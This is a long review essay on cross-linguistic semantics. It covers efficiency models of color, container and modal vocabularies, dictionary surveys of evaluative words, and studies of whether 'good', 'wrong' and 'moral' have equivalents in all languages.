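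The number *β* sets how much weight accuracy gets relative to simplicity. A word cannot give the listener more information about the color than about the speaker's meaning, so if *β* is 1 or less, the accuracy gained from extra words never outweighs the complexity they add. As *β* rises above 1, the best vocabulary has more and finer categories. The frontier is the curve formed by plotting the best vocabulary for every value of *β*.

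This formula favors compact categories because the meanings are blurred. The meanings of two neighboring greens overlap, so speakers lose little by giving both the same name. They lose more by merging a red and a green, whose meanings do not overlap. The preference for compact categories therefore comes from human color perception, which the modelers built into the model at the start.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found that color vocabularies are close to the frontier, and that small changes in *β* account for much of the variation between languages. The model also allows for disagreement among speakers about borderline colors. The best vocabularies for successive values of *β* roughly follow the order in which Berlin and Kay thought color terms develop. The main exception is languages with three color terms, whose categories differ somewhat from the optimal ones.

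But being close to the frontier is fairly easy. In *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial color vocabularies. Each word had a randomly chosen central color, and speakers were less likely to use the word for colors further from that center. These vocabularies tended to be more efficient than real ones of similar complexity. About 38 percent did not closely resemble the vocabulary of any language in the World Color Survey, and those were also more efficient than the real ones.

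Efficiency rules out scattered categories, such as a word for red and green but not the colors between them, but it allows many compact systems that no surveyed language uses. This also weakens some historical evidence. Over 40 years, speakers of Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, added new color terms, and their vocabulary stayed close to the frontier. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out that it might have drifted away without a pressure for efficiency. But if most compact vocabularies are near the frontier, a language could change a lot and still stay near it.

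### Containers, animals and historical accident

Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, extended the information bottleneck to objects that do not lie on a simple perceptual scale. They used the names that Dutch and French speakers gave to pictures of 192 household containers, and measured similarity by how often 65 Dutch speakers put two containers in the same pile. They then created 10,000 hypothetical systems per language by keeping the pattern of naming but shuffling the containers. Both real systems were more efficient than all 10,000 of their shuffled versions, with inefficiency scores of 0.16 for Dutch and 0.18 for French, against shuffled averages of 0.29 and 0.31.

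This test was fairly easy to pass, because shuffling assigns each word to containers that look nothing alike. Dutch and French are also related, neighboring languages. The researchers estimated communicative need partly from the names they were trying to explain, though they got similar results when they assumed that speakers needed to refer to all the containers equally often.

For animals, they used the anthropologist Cecil Brown's proposal about the order in which broad animal terms develop, which he based on data from 144 languages. Words for fish, birds and snakes come first, followed by words for mammals and for worms and small insects. A sequence of optimal systems reproduced parts of this order. Brown's data were rough and critics have questioned them, so the match is only suggestive.

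Xu and colleagues tested the efficiency of container names more stringently by examining chaining, in which speakers extend a word from one thing to a similar thing, then from that to another, until the first and last may have little in common. Chained categories can be inefficient. In an artificial example with eight objects, two long chains lost more information than two compact groups of the same size.

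To look for chaining, they took the 60 containers from Malt's experiment and estimated when each came into use by finding when its English name began to appear regularly in American books. "Glass bottle" dates from 1801, "baby bottle" from 1928 and "spray bottle" from 1962. They then introduced the containers one by one in that order and tried to predict each one's name. A rule that copied the name of the most similar earlier container did better than one that compared the new container with whole categories. The copying rule did worse when they put the containers in random order, which suggests that the real order of invention mattered.

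Xu and colleagues next compared each of the English, Spanish and Mandarin systems with 100,000 hypothetical ones that had the same number of words covering the same numbers of containers. They built the hypothetical systems by chaining, so that the categories would not be too scattered. The real systems still lost significantly less information, although the result was weakest for Mandarin (p < 0.03). However, the dates and the estimates of need came from American English even for the Spanish and Mandarin names.

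Bottles and jars show that a boundary can be both efficient and conventional. If spray bottles had appeared before glass ones, English speakers might now divide these containers differently but just as efficiently. Value words could develop in the same way. English speakers apply "steal" to ideas and jokes as well as goods. A community that had extended its word for taking goods to different acts could have a different but equally useful vocabulary of wrongdoing.

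### How often speakers need each meaning

Precise words are more useful for things people talk about more often. Suppose speakers refer to brothers three times as often as to sisters, but equally often to older and younger siblings of each sex. If a language with only "brother" and "sister" replaces "brother" with separate words for older and younger brothers, it reduces listeners' uncertainty about which kind of sibling is meant by 0.75 bits on average. Doing the same for sisters adds just as much complexity but reduces uncertainty by only 0.25 bits. Languages with equally efficient vocabularies can therefore differ because their speakers talk about different things.

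Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, estimated the communicative need for colors in 130 languages. In their model, the best example of a color term is the average of the colors it covers, weighted by need, so frequent talk about bright reds would pull the best "red" toward them. They inferred these needs from the best examples that speakers had chosen. On average, need was up to 36 times as high for some colors, such as bright yellows and reds, as for others, such as browns and blue-green pastels. The most needed colors tended to be those of salient objects, including the ripe fruits that primates eat.

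Needs also varied considerably between languages, and geography and local plant and animal life explained part of the difference. Because the method assumes that color vocabularies are efficient, its estimates alone cannot show that the vocabularies are efficient. But Twomey and colleagues used the estimates to predict which color chips each term would cover, and they had not used this information to fit the model. The predictions were better than those that assumed equal need for all colors.

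*Conceptual similarity and communicative need shape colexification* (2021) offers more direct evidence that need matters, because the experimenters controlled it. Pairs of people played a communication game with a small artificial vocabulary. Most pairs ended at or near an optimal compromise, and they tended to use different words for meanings that the game often required them to distinguish.

Need may also explain why languages are more precise about some subjects than others. *Communicative need modulates lexical precision across semantic domains* (Bradford, Thomas and Xu, 2022) compared nine subjects, including animals, clothing and time, in seven languages. For each concept, it counted the meanings covered by the narrowest available word, and it estimated need from word frequencies in news texts. In every language, the subjects that people wrote about more often tended to have more precise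 words. Kinship was the exception, with less precise words than its frequency would predict. This is a difficulty for the theory, since kinship is one of its best-known successes. Listeners may usually be able to tell from context which aunt or brother a speaker means, which would make extra words less useful than the model implies.

### Learning as a rival explanation

*Simple kinship systems are more learnable* describes three experiments in which people learned artificial kinship terms. They learned simpler systems more easily, and their mistakes tended to make a system simpler but less informative. Ease of learning could therefore explain why efficient vocabularies are simple, but something else must keep them precise. A likely cause is conversation, where speakers will not be understood if their words are too vague.

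Researchers study how learning changes language over the long term with iterated learning, in which each generation learns a language from the previous generation's output. Carlsson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which chains of human learners began with random color categories and ended with ones resembling those in the World Color Survey. A reanalysis found that the categories had also become more informative, but other researchers replied that learning only makes categories simpler. The participants already had color words and may have drifted back toward familiar categories.

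Artificial learners do not have this problem. Carlsson and colleagues simulated pairs of neural networks, one a speaker and the other a listener. Each new speaker learned from 300 examples that the previous speaker had produced after playing a game with its listener. The new pair then played the same game, in which they scored higher the closer the listener's guess was to the right color. After up to 250 generations, the vocabularies were efficient and tended to resemble human ones more closely than the random efficient vocabularies did. They stayed within the human range of complexity even when the networks could have used 100 words. Neither learning alone nor communication alone gave this result as clearly.

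Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also found that neural networks learn color vocabularies more easily if the categories are convex, meaning that every color between two members of a category also belongs to it. The networks had no previous experience, but the experiment represented colors in CIELAB, which is based on human judgements of similarity. Human perception had therefore already determined which colors were close together. Different categories might be convex for a learner with other senses, so the result doesn't show that the same categories are natural for any learner.

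In their survey of this research, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik call most such results "how-possibly" explanations. The models show that a pressure for efficiency or ease of learning could have produced the observed pattern, but not that it did. Efficient vocabularies also tend to be simple and easy to learn, so researchers cannot identify the pressure responsible from a vocabulary's position near the frontier alone. To separate the causes, they would have to remove one pressure at a time and check whether the model still predicted real vocabularies.

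Phylogenetic research has found no universal pattern in how kinship terminologies change. This counts against any theory that all languages go through the same stages. The finding is compatible with efficiency, because languages can move between good systems by different routes, but it also means that efficiency has not yet helped predict how a particular language will change next.

The theory thus predicts a frontier of good systems, and history and local needs help determine which one a community has. The frontier depends on what people find similar, which definitions they find simple and what they need to discuss. A non-human learner that differed in these respects would have a different frontier, and might have no use for any system on ours. If a set of value words proved efficient, we could reject the idea that it was merely familiar, but we could not conclude that every learner would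 arrive at it.

### What a model of value words would need

To analyze the efficiency of "immoral" and *bu daode*, researchers would need a measure of distance between acts that doesn't rely on value words. Nobody has yet devised one. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik warn of circularity when linguists construct a space of meanings from the words they want to explain. If we counted spitting and swearing as similar because many languages condemn them with the same word, we would inevitably find that value words cover similar acts. Asking people to sort acts into piles would be safer, although they may still silently name the acts as they sort.

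The model would also need an estimate of how often speakers in each community need to talk about each act. Word counts are a poor guide, because newspapers report murders much more often than queue-jumping, although most people have many more occasions to complain about queue-jumping. If people in Beijing and in Western cities differ in how often they need to discuss public manners, this might explain part of the difference between *bu daode* and "immoral". Researchers would have to measure those needs independently, since otherwise they could invent a need to fit any boundary they found.

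The loss is the hardest thing to define. In the color model, a word succeeds if the listener can identify the color. But people who call an act cruel are often talking to someone who already knows which act they mean. They are expressing a judgement or urging a response, and under the color model the word would carry no information. A better measure might be how well the listener can predict the speaker's attitude or decide what to do next. It would also have to give more weight to misunderstandings with worse consequences. For example, someone choosing an accountant could lose money by taking "dishonest" to mean "tactless".

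Researchers do not seem to have attempted such an analysis for words like "cruel" or "unfair". Bradford and colleagues included nouns for emotions among their nine subject areas, but had enough data on them in only four languages. They measured the precision of emotion words as a group and did not examine where the boundaries between emotions fall. They left out social relations because the meanings of words such as "friend" and "guest" probably vary between cultures. Many value words would pose the same problem.

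### "Must", "may" and prohibition

The closest existing work is on modals, words such as "must" and "may" that describe what is necessary or possible. Linguists distinguish a modal's force, which is strong for "must" and weak for "may", from its flavor. The flavor can be epistemic, concerning what the evidence supports ("it must be raining"), or deontic, concerning what the rules require or permit ("you must upload your homework"). English modals generally have a fixed force but can vary in flavor. In St'át'imcets, a language of British Columbia, the word *k'a* is always epistemic but can mean either "must" or "may".

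In *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology*, Imel, Guo and Steinert-Threlkeld compared the modals of 27 languages with many hypothetical systems to test an explanation for a proposed universal, that force and flavor combine freely. If a word can express both strong epistemic and weak deontic meanings, it should also express weak epistemic and strong deontic ones. The universal would allow an invented word that meant only "probably true, as far as the evidence goes", but not one that meant only "the evidence shows that" and "the rules permit".

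The study measured a modal's complexity by the number of basic features in its shortest definition. "May" needs three features because it is weak and either epistemic or deontic. A word for only epistemic possibility and deontic necessity needs four (weak and epistemic, or strong and deontic). To measure informativeness, the study gave a listener half a point for guessing the force and half for guessing the flavor. Every optimal system obeyed the universal, systems were more efficient when more of their modals obeyed it, and real systems were more efficient than hypothetical ones.

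These results bring the theory closer to value concepts, since deontic modals express obligation and permission. But "deontic" covers homework instructions as well as moral duties, so the analysis does not separate morality from other rules. The model also has only two degrees of force, so it leaves out "ought", which is weaker than "must" and stronger than "may". Finally, it estimates communicative needs from an English corpus and applies them to all 27 languages. In that corpus, references to what rules require were about six times as common as references to what they permit, which may not hold in other communities.

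*Deontic priority in the lexicalization of impossibility modals* (Uegaki, Mucha and colleagues, 2023) reports a pattern that bears more directly on conduct. If a language has a word for any kind of impossibility, it has one for prohibition. The efficiency model accounts for this if the researchers give extra value to successful communication about rules. People may well have more to lose from misunderstanding a prohibition than from misunderstanding a remark about what cannot be true, but so far the extra value is an assumption that makes the model fit. To test it, researchers would have to measure how much people lose from each kind of misunderstanding, independently of which words their languages have.

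## Dictionary surveys of evaluative words

Nobody has yet mapped words like "cruel" or "unjust" with a naming experiment or an efficiency model, but lexicographers have recorded such words in many languages. Although dictionaries give little idea of which acts a word covers, they let researchers survey a whole vocabulary without deciding in advance which value words to look for.

### 16,857 terms for people

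Saucier and colleagues looked for the most widespread concepts for describing people. They used an atlas of 862 traditional cultures to choose 12 languages whose speakers' ways of life varied about as much as ways of life do worldwide. The Wik-Mungkan of Australia, for example, traditionally hunted and gathered in very small communities, while the Mara of South Asia farmed and had an aristocracy. For each language, they used the best dictionary with English definitions. The dictionaries ranged from 4,200 to 30,000 entries.

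Two of the researchers read each dictionary entry by entry and extracted any term that could describe a person, including terms for moods, health, looks and rank. They kept every term that either of them had picked, 16,857 in all. They then counted how many languages had definitions containing each English root.

Twenty-eight concepts appeared in all 12 languages, and another 41 appeared in 11 of them. The table gives counts for some of the evaluative words. Counts below ten come from a second, stricter analysis, which included only terms that clearly described people.

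| Languages (of 12) | Evaluative words |
|---|---|
| 12 | good, bad, useless, disobedient, ashamed, stupid |
| 11 | evil, humble, wise, foolish, right, wrong |
| 10 | liar, trustworthy, wicked, brave |
| 9 | just, generous, greedy |
| 8 | honest, selfish |
| 6 | cruel |
| 5 | sincere, corrupt |
| 2 | loyal, tolerant |

Some of the counts include loose matches. Supyire, a West African language, has a word for "usefulness" rather than "useless", and the Hopi dictionary has only "obedient". Even with these matches included, the list of shared concepts is short, and Saucier and colleagues describe them as "islands in a sea of intercultural variability".

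Thick concepts, which have definite descriptive content, can recur across many languages. "Disobedient" and "ashamed" are examples, and both appear in all 12 languages. Vague words are easier to match, which fits the recurrence of "good" and "bad" and the low count for "cruel". But the researchers also had ratings, for 168 of the terms, of how broad a range of behavior each one covers, and breadth had almost no correlation with the number of languages.

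The thick concepts that recur seem to concern situations that arise in any group. The Maasai and the Enga of New Guinea traditionally had no local headman, yet both have a word for "disobedient", perhaps because children everywhere have parents to defy. Small egalitarian bands also had no fewer words for people than larger, more hierarchical societies.

### What an English definition leaves out

Saucier and colleagues deliberately used dictionaries that start from the local language. If they had instead looked up the nearest equivalents of English words, they would have found English speakers' concerns in every language. The lexicographers had no stake in the researchers' theories, but missionaries compiled several of the dictionaries, and someone who hopes to translate the Bible has particular reasons to look for words meaning "evil", "wicked" and "humble".

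English also has an unusually large number of near-synonyms, so a low count for one English word is poor evidence that speakers lack the concept. "Loyal" appears in only two languages and "trustworthy" in ten, but a lexicographer could reasonably have chosen either for a word describing a faithful friend. "Bold" and "brave" each appear in ten languages, yet at least one of them appears in every language.

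High counts can mislead in the opposite direction, because the same English word may stand for quite different local words. Wood, Gurven and Goldberg (2020), in *Ubiquitous Personality-Trait Concepts in 13 Diverse and Isolated Languages*, give an example from the Mara dictionary, which defines a single term with words including "daring", "trustworthy", "confident", "insane" and "idiotic". Splitting this definition into separate words would credit the language with several traits that English speakers consider unrelated or even opposed. The Mara term may well describe one recognizable kind of person, but no English word matches it.

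Dictionaries also leave words out. Nearly half of the 41 concepts missing from one language were missing from Kuna, which is spoken in Panama and Colombia. Its dictionary had no entry for "dead", "thirsty" or "pain". Wood and colleagues found all three in a second Kuna dictionary, along with "evil", so "evil" belongs in the top row of the table.

If every language has a word for some concept, but each dictionary has a 5 percent chance of omitting the word or translating it another way, the concept has a 54 percent chance of appearing in all 12 dictionaries, a 34 percent chance of appearing in 11 and a 10 percent chance of appearing in ten. A difference of one or two languages, like the one between "good" and "wicked", is therefore weak evidence that one concept is universal and the other is not.

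### Clusters of synonyms in 13 languages

Wood and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of synonyms by counting groups of words instead of single words. They took 100 clusters of English trait words from earlier personality research. One cluster contains "brave", "courageous" and "daring". They reused the 12 sets of terms, consulted second dictionaries for Kuna and Enga, and added Tsimane, a language of lowland Bolivia. One researcher matched definitions to clusters by meaning, even when the two shared no words, and a second rater checked some of the matches.

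Both raters found nine concepts in all 13 languages: cheerfulness, lethargy, rudeness, stinginess, deceit, laziness, fear, intelligence and stupidity. They agreed on another six in at least 12 languages, including courage, conceit and cunning. The 100 clusters cover fairly stable personality traits, so "good", "bad" and "ashamed" could not appear on either list. The new method depends less on particular English words, but it still depends on how English speakers group traits.

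Three of the nine concepts are about how people treat others, and all three are faults. The nine include deceit, but the cluster containing "moral", "honest" and "truthful" was not common enough to appear on either list. Generosity is also missing from the nine, although stinginess is included. Wood and colleagues suggest that stinginess matters especially in communities that depend on sharing food. More generally, people may need to warn one another about a cheat more than they need to point out someone who behaves as expected. The pattern has exceptions, since Saucier and colleagues found "humble" in more languages than "proud", and "love" in more than "hate".

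Matching definitions to clusters required judgement, and the two raters chose the same main cluster for only 64 percent of a random sample of 380 definitions. Languages with more person-describing terms in their dictionaries matched more clusters (the correlation was 0.84), so some apparent gaps may reflect short dictionaries.

Other gaps are real. Tsimane had no match for 24 concepts that were fairly common in other languages. In 2018 one of the researchers, who had worked with the Tsimane since 1999, asked native speakers about these concepts. The speakers had no single word for any of the 24, and for 12 they could not offer even a phrase that captured the idea. A community can evidently manage with far fewer words for character than English has.

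### Evaluation as a dimension of meaning

The psychologist Charles Osgood studied how words relate in meaning, which word counts do not show. In his method, the semantic differential, people rate all kinds of things on scales between opposites, such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. If people tend to rate the same things as good, pleasant and beautiful, those three scales probably reflect one underlying dimension. In research covering 21 languages, Osgood and colleagues repeatedly found three such dimensions: evaluation, potency (how strong something seems) and activity (how fast or lively it seems). Evaluation was the dominant one.

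The dictionary survey fits this result. All 12 languages have words for "good", "bad", "strong" and "weak", and 11 have words for "quick" and "slow". The other words that worked well in Osgood's evaluative scales vary more. Saucier and colleagues found "beautiful" in all 12 languages, "ugly" in nine, "pleasant" and "nice" in only five, and "awful" in one. People may therefore share a dimension of evaluation but only some of the words for it.

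Osgood's finding is stronger evidence that the contrast is natural than a pair of dictionary entries would be, because it concerns how people judge things in general. They rate food, weather and tools on the same scale as other people, so a ripe mango and an honest neighbor both end up near "good". The finding therefore supports the idea that humans everywhere sort things into those to seek and those to avoid, but it doesn't show that they treat moral goodness as a separate kind.

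### Wierzbicka's semantic primitives

Wierzbicka also concludes that "good" and "bad" are universal, but by analyzing meanings. Her Natural Semantic Metalanguage is a small vocabulary of semantic primitives, meanings too simple to define without using more complicated ones. In *On folk conceptions of mind*, Wierzbicka (2006) identifies universal concepts as those for which all languages have distinct words. She counts GOOD and BAD among the primitives and tries to explain more complex value words by paraphrasing them in this basic vocabulary.

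In the 2006 article, for example, Wierzbicka avoids the words "moral", "right" and "wrong" when she restates a question about how people in different cultures think about conduct. She assumes that people everywhere think "people can do bad things, people can do good things", and then asks how people in different places think about this. One attraction of the method is that speakers of any language could, in principle, check a description of their own values without first learning an English concept.

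Wierzbicka holds that "right", "wrong", "moral" and "fair" are not universal. Her *Moral sense* (2007) traces the English phrase from John Locke's philosophy through the British moralists to Charles Darwin. She argues that modern scientists who describe a "moral sense" as part of human nature, such as Marc Hauser and Richard Dawkins, are seeing humanity through the English language. Her warning about the label is fair, but the history of a phrase cannot show that what it refers to is equally recent, since oxygen, for example, existed long before it was named in the 18th century.

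Critics of the method point out that the words for primitives usually have several meanings. A language's word for GOOD might also mean "tasty" or "healthy". Wierzbicka and her colleagues reply that only one of the word's senses has to match the primitive. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because an analyst who expects to find a matching sense can often propose one. Other scholars think she accepts too few concepts as universal. Many researchers in comparative ethics take moral obligation to be universal, while Wierzbicka suspects that even "loyalty" is parochial.

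### The conflict over "right" and "wrong"

Saucier and colleagues found a word for "right" in every language they surveyed except Inuktitut, and a word for "wrong" in every language except Kuna, which seems to contradict Wierzbicka. But they put both words in a group of terms that may not always apply to people. The same group contains "straight" and "crooked", and English "right" originally meant "straight". Some of the words they found may describe a path, a piece of work or an answer, and have little to do with conduct.

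Both sides could also be right, since a word can be adequately translated as "wrong" without having the specific meaning Wierzbicka is looking for. A definition that says only "wrong" doesn't show whether the word has that meaning, because the English word covers both mistakes and misdeeds.

Examples of use could settle whether a word means "wrong", "bad" or "mistaken". Consider a mistake in arithmetic, a skillful and deliberate theft, and a rotten yam. English speakers call the arithmetic and the theft wrong, but not the yam. They call the theft and the yam bad. If speakers of another language apply a word to the arithmetic but not to the theft, it means something like "mistaken". If they apply it to the theft and the yam, it is closer to "bad". Only a word that they apply to the theft but not to the yam would be a good candidate for "wrong", and researchers would still have to check whether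 it covers the same range of misdeeds. Fuller dictionaries have example sentences that would help, but a count of English roots leaves them out.

### Whether English "good" has one meaning

If we hold "wrong" to this standard, we should hold "good" to it too. Saucier and colleagues treat moral goodness and competence as separate meanings of English "good", but philosophers disagree about how many meanings the word has.

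Some philosophers think a single structure underlies the many uses of "good". Mankowitz (2026), in *The form of good*, considers 13 constructions, including "good with children", "a good knife" and "it is good to have pets". Peter Geach suggested that the meaning of such sentences always involves a noun, even when speakers leave it out. Stephen Finlay holds that "good" always relates three propositions, some of which the listener has to supply. On his view, "Liquorice is good" might be short for "Liquorice is good for children to eat as a bribe".

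Finlay's evidence is that the longer sentence seems only to spell out what the shorter one meant. Mankowitz replies that this impression is unreliable. Anyone who hears "Ylva ate" will assume that she ate somewhere, but that does not mean the sentence has a hidden slot for the place. Another argument is that "This knife is good" can be true in one context and false in another. Mankowitz accepts that "good" can depend on context, but denies that every sentence must therefore contain the same hidden elements. On this account, the apparent differences between the constructions are real.

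That conclusion is compatible with "good" having a single meaning, unlike "bank". A common test for ambiguity is to apply a word to two things at once and see whether the sentence sounds odd. "The toddler and the tower are both tall" sounds odd, even though "tall" has a single meaning that depends on a standard of comparison. "Her knife and her character are both good" also sounds odd, but "good" could work the same way, with one standard for knives and another for characters.

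The dispute affects what the dictionary survey can show. If "good" has one meaning with a changing standard, the 12 dictionaries may well record a single shared concept. If it has several meanings, a language could have one word for good knives and good hunters and another for good deeds, and a lexicographer might translate both as "good". To check for such splits, researchers would have to ask which of the 13 constructions take the same word in each language. Philosophers could still dispute whether even a perfect match would prove that speakers share a concept.

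### Machery's argument from the missing word "moral"

In *Delineating the Moral Domain*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2012) follows Wierzbicka in holding that every language can express "ought", "good" and "bad", but that some cannot translate "moral". Speakers of those languages have no word that separates what is morally bad from what is bad in other ways. Machery regards this as part of a small body of evidence for the "tantalizing possibility" that the distinction between moral and other norms is not universal.

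Later work develops this suggestion. *Beyond the Moral Domain* (Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika 2019) notes that one might treat the missing words as indirect evidence against a universal moral domain. In *The normative sense* (2018), O'Neill and Machery conclude that the distinction between moral and conventional norms is probably not universal, although they think people everywhere may experience some norms as imposed from outside.

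The argument from missing words to missing distinctions depends on a premise that Machery's 2012 article does not state, that every language would have a word for any distinction basic to human thought. The concepts "good", "bad" and "ought" seem to support this premise, since they are plausibly basic and every language has words for them. The dictionary survey covered only words that describe people, so it provides evidence for "good" and "bad" but not for "ought".

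To support the claim that some languages cannot translate "moral", Machery uses a colleague's example, which is apparently Hindi. But Hindi dictionaries do translate the word, usually as *naitik*, so the claim must be that *naitik* differs in meaning from "moral". This raises the same difficulty as "wrong" did.

The premise is doubtful, because people can have a capacity without a widespread word for it. Many psychologists consider disgust a basic human emotion, for example, yet Saucier and colleagues found the word in fewer than ten languages. In many of the 12 languages, the word for "dirty" also covers "disgusting". People who use one word for both presumably still feel disgust, but not toward everything dirty. Hunger, thirst and pain are weaker examples. Each was missing from one of the 12 dictionaries, but the second Kuna dictionary had words for thirst and pain, and the absence of "hungry"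 from the Mara dictionary is more likely an accident of translation than a real gap.

As another example, English speakers say "many coins" but "much money", and they easily sort unfamiliar nouns into the same two classes. They make this distinction constantly but rarely need to talk about it, and most have never heard the terms "count noun" and "mass noun".

People could treat moral norms in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes experiments in which the psychologist Elliot Turiel and colleagues found that young children react very differently to one child hitting another than to a child wearing pajamas to school. If children whose language has no word for "moral" also reacted differently to the two, they would have the distinction without the name. Only studies of their judgements can show whether they do.

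The lack of a word like "moral" is better evidence about what people discuss than about which concepts they have. Speakers who condemn theft, spitting and disrespect to parents can name each fault separately. They would need the word only to say that some of these faults belong to a special kind, and people in many communities may seldom discuss that.

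## Comparing word meanings across languages in text and word lists

Dictionaries can show that two languages each have a word for "brave", but not whether speakers use the two words alike. To compare usage on a large scale, some researchers use collections of text to find which words appear in similar contexts. Others search word lists for colexification, where one word covers two meanings. Both methods cover far more words than a naming experiment could, and neither requires a chart of possible acts. But they have led researchers to opposite conclusions about whether culture affects the meanings of basic words.

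### Scoring a word by its neighbors

English speakers use "impressed" favorably, while its usual Italian translation, *impressionato*, is less positive. Asking bilingual people about such differences would take too long for a thousand words in dozens of languages, so *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compares word embeddings instead. It covers 1,010 everyday meanings from a collection of translated word lists in 41 languages, with separate embeddings for each language based on its edition of Wikipedia.

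They measured semantic alignment, the degree to which translation equivalents stand in the same relations to other words in their own languages. To compare English "beautiful" with French *beau*, for example, they first found the 100 words on the English list with embeddings closest to that of "beautiful". They then translated these neighbors into French and measured how close each translation was to *beau*. The alignment from English to French is the correlation between the two sets of measurements:

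*a*(English → French) = corr[*s*(beautiful, *n*), *s*(*beau*, *n*′)]

Here *n* is each English neighbor in turn, *n*′ is its French translation, and *s* is the closeness of two words in the same language. Thompson and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the nearest neighbors of *beau* and averaged the two correlations. The score is 1 if the neighbors have the same relative closeness in both languages and 0 if closeness in one language is uncorrelated with closeness in the other.

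"Beautiful" and *beau* align poorly. "Colorful" has a closeness of 0.55 to "beautiful", but its French translation has a closeness of only 0.22 to *beau*. The translations of "rich" and "sad" are about as close to *beau* as the English words are to "beautiful", so the drop is uneven, which lowers the correlation. The nearest neighbors of *beau* in French include the words for brother, father and son, probably because French uses *beau* in its terms for in-laws, such as *beau-frère* for a brother-in-law. The low score therefore partly reflects how French speakers name relatives, and is weak evidence that they have a different idea of beauty.

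The example also shows a problem with value words. "Sad" is among the neighbors of "beautiful", although one describes something unwelcome and the other something attractive. Embeddings place words near each other when they appear in similar contexts, and opposites often do. People write about both good decisions and bad decisions, for example. Two languages could therefore align well on "good" even if their speakers disagreed about which decisions were good.

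### Weekdays agree better than branches

The table shows the average alignment of some meanings across all the pairs of languages.

| Meaning | Alignment |
|---|---|
| The best-aligned words for numbers, time and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Branch, feather | 0.12 |

As a benchmark, Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using embeddings from two collections of English text. The average alignment was only 0.53, so by comparison the score for "dog" is fairly high and the score for "sad" is not low.

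Alignment scores for single words are rough. Across 201 pairs of Dutch and English words, they had a correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar the translations were, so they account for about 11 percent of the variation in those ratings. Averages over whole domains of meaning are more dependable, with a correlation of 0.60.

Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a word's concreteness and how well its meaning aligns across languages. If words labeled divisions that everyone can see in the world, concrete words should align better than abstract ones. The best-aligned words belong to tightly organized systems. For example, the words for five and ten have much the same relation to each other in any language with a base-ten counting system.

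Counting in tens and the seven-day week are cultural inventions. Branches grow wherever there are trees, yet "branch" has one of the lowest scores. High alignment is poor evidence that a category is natural, because a convention that has spread around the world can produce it too. A phrase such as "human rights" might align very well simply because governments have translated the same declarations into many languages.

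Thompson and colleagues divided their words into 21 domains, and "Emotions and values" had the seventh-lowest average alignment, below kinship, animals and food but above motion and household objects. This is weak evidence about value concepts, since the domain combines feelings with values.

To test for the influence of culture, the researchers compared societies on 92 non-linguistic traits, including how people obtain food and whom they marry. Languages with more similar cultures aligned better, even after controlling for geography and shared linguistic history. Culture, geography and history together explained about 36 percent of the variation in alignment between languages. The correlation with culture was strongest for food and drink, time, animals and the body. It was among the weakest for emotion, and not statistically significant, so we cannot assume that the general result holds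 for evaluative words.

### One word for grief and regret

In Persian, *ænduh* means both grief and regret. In one dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, *dard* means both grief and anxiety. People often extend a word to something that seems similar, so Persian speakers may see grief as more like regret, while Dargwa speakers may see it as more like anxiety. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) looked for such overlaps among 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages from 20 families.

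For each family, they built a network in which two concepts had a stronger link if more languages used one word for both. They divided each network into clusters of closely linked concepts and compared the clusters of every two families using the adjusted Rand index. This index is based on how many pairs of concepts are in the same cluster in both families or in different clusters in both. A score of 1 means the clusters are identical, and 0 means they match no better than expected by chance.

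The average score was 0.09 for emotions, compared with 0.35 for colors. Some of the disagreement could come from sparse data, because a concept with no recorded links ends up in a cluster of its own. When Jackson and colleagues kept only the comparisons in which two families agreed more than expected by chance, the averages rose to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colors. Selecting the better matches would raise any average, so the gap between emotions and colors is more informative than the new figures.

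The families group emotions differently, which could matter to a translator. Tai-Kadai languages, such as Thai, link "anxiety" closely to "fear", while Austroasiatic languages, such as Vietnamese, link it more closely to "grief" and "regret". "Anger" is close to "envy" in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, but to "hate", "bad" and "proud" in Austronesian languages. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *The Meaning of Emotion*, "surprise" is close to "fear" in Austronesian languages but to "hope" and "want" in Tai-Kadai ones. Geographically closer families tend to have more similar clusters, which suggests that contact or common ancestry explains part of the pattern.

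Jackson and colleagues also looked for dimensions that organize the clusters in every family. They asked 200 people online to rate the concepts on six dimensions, then tested how much worse they could predict the clusters without each one. Predictions worsened most without valence (how pleasant an emotion is) in 13 of the 19 families they could analyze, and without activation (how aroused the body is) in the other six. Certainty, dominance, sociability and the tendency to approach or avoid something mattered much less.

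The study used the same people's ratings for all the families, but this did not guarantee agreement between them. If speakers in some family grouped emotions without regard to pleasantness, outsiders' ratings of pleasantness would not predict their groups. The finding also fits Osgood's evidence that evaluation is the main dimension of word meaning. There are exceptions, though. Some Austronesian languages use one word for "pity" and "love", so their speakers either regard pity more warmly than English speakers do or regard love as sadder.

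Value words might follow a similar pattern, in which people everywhere distinguish good from bad but draw the boundaries between particular faults differently. A network of 24 emotion concepts cannot establish this, but researchers could apply the same method to words for faults, such as "greedy", "cruel" and "cowardly".

### "Good" and "bad" in 61 languages

One study of multiple meanings does include the two thinnest value words, "good" and "bad". *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network* (Liang, Xu and Ran, 2024) collected the dictionary senses of 60 basic words in 61 languages from 13 families. Words for "good" averaged 5.62 senses, more than any other words except those for "go", and words for "bad" averaged 4.64. English is therefore not unusual in using "good" for many things.

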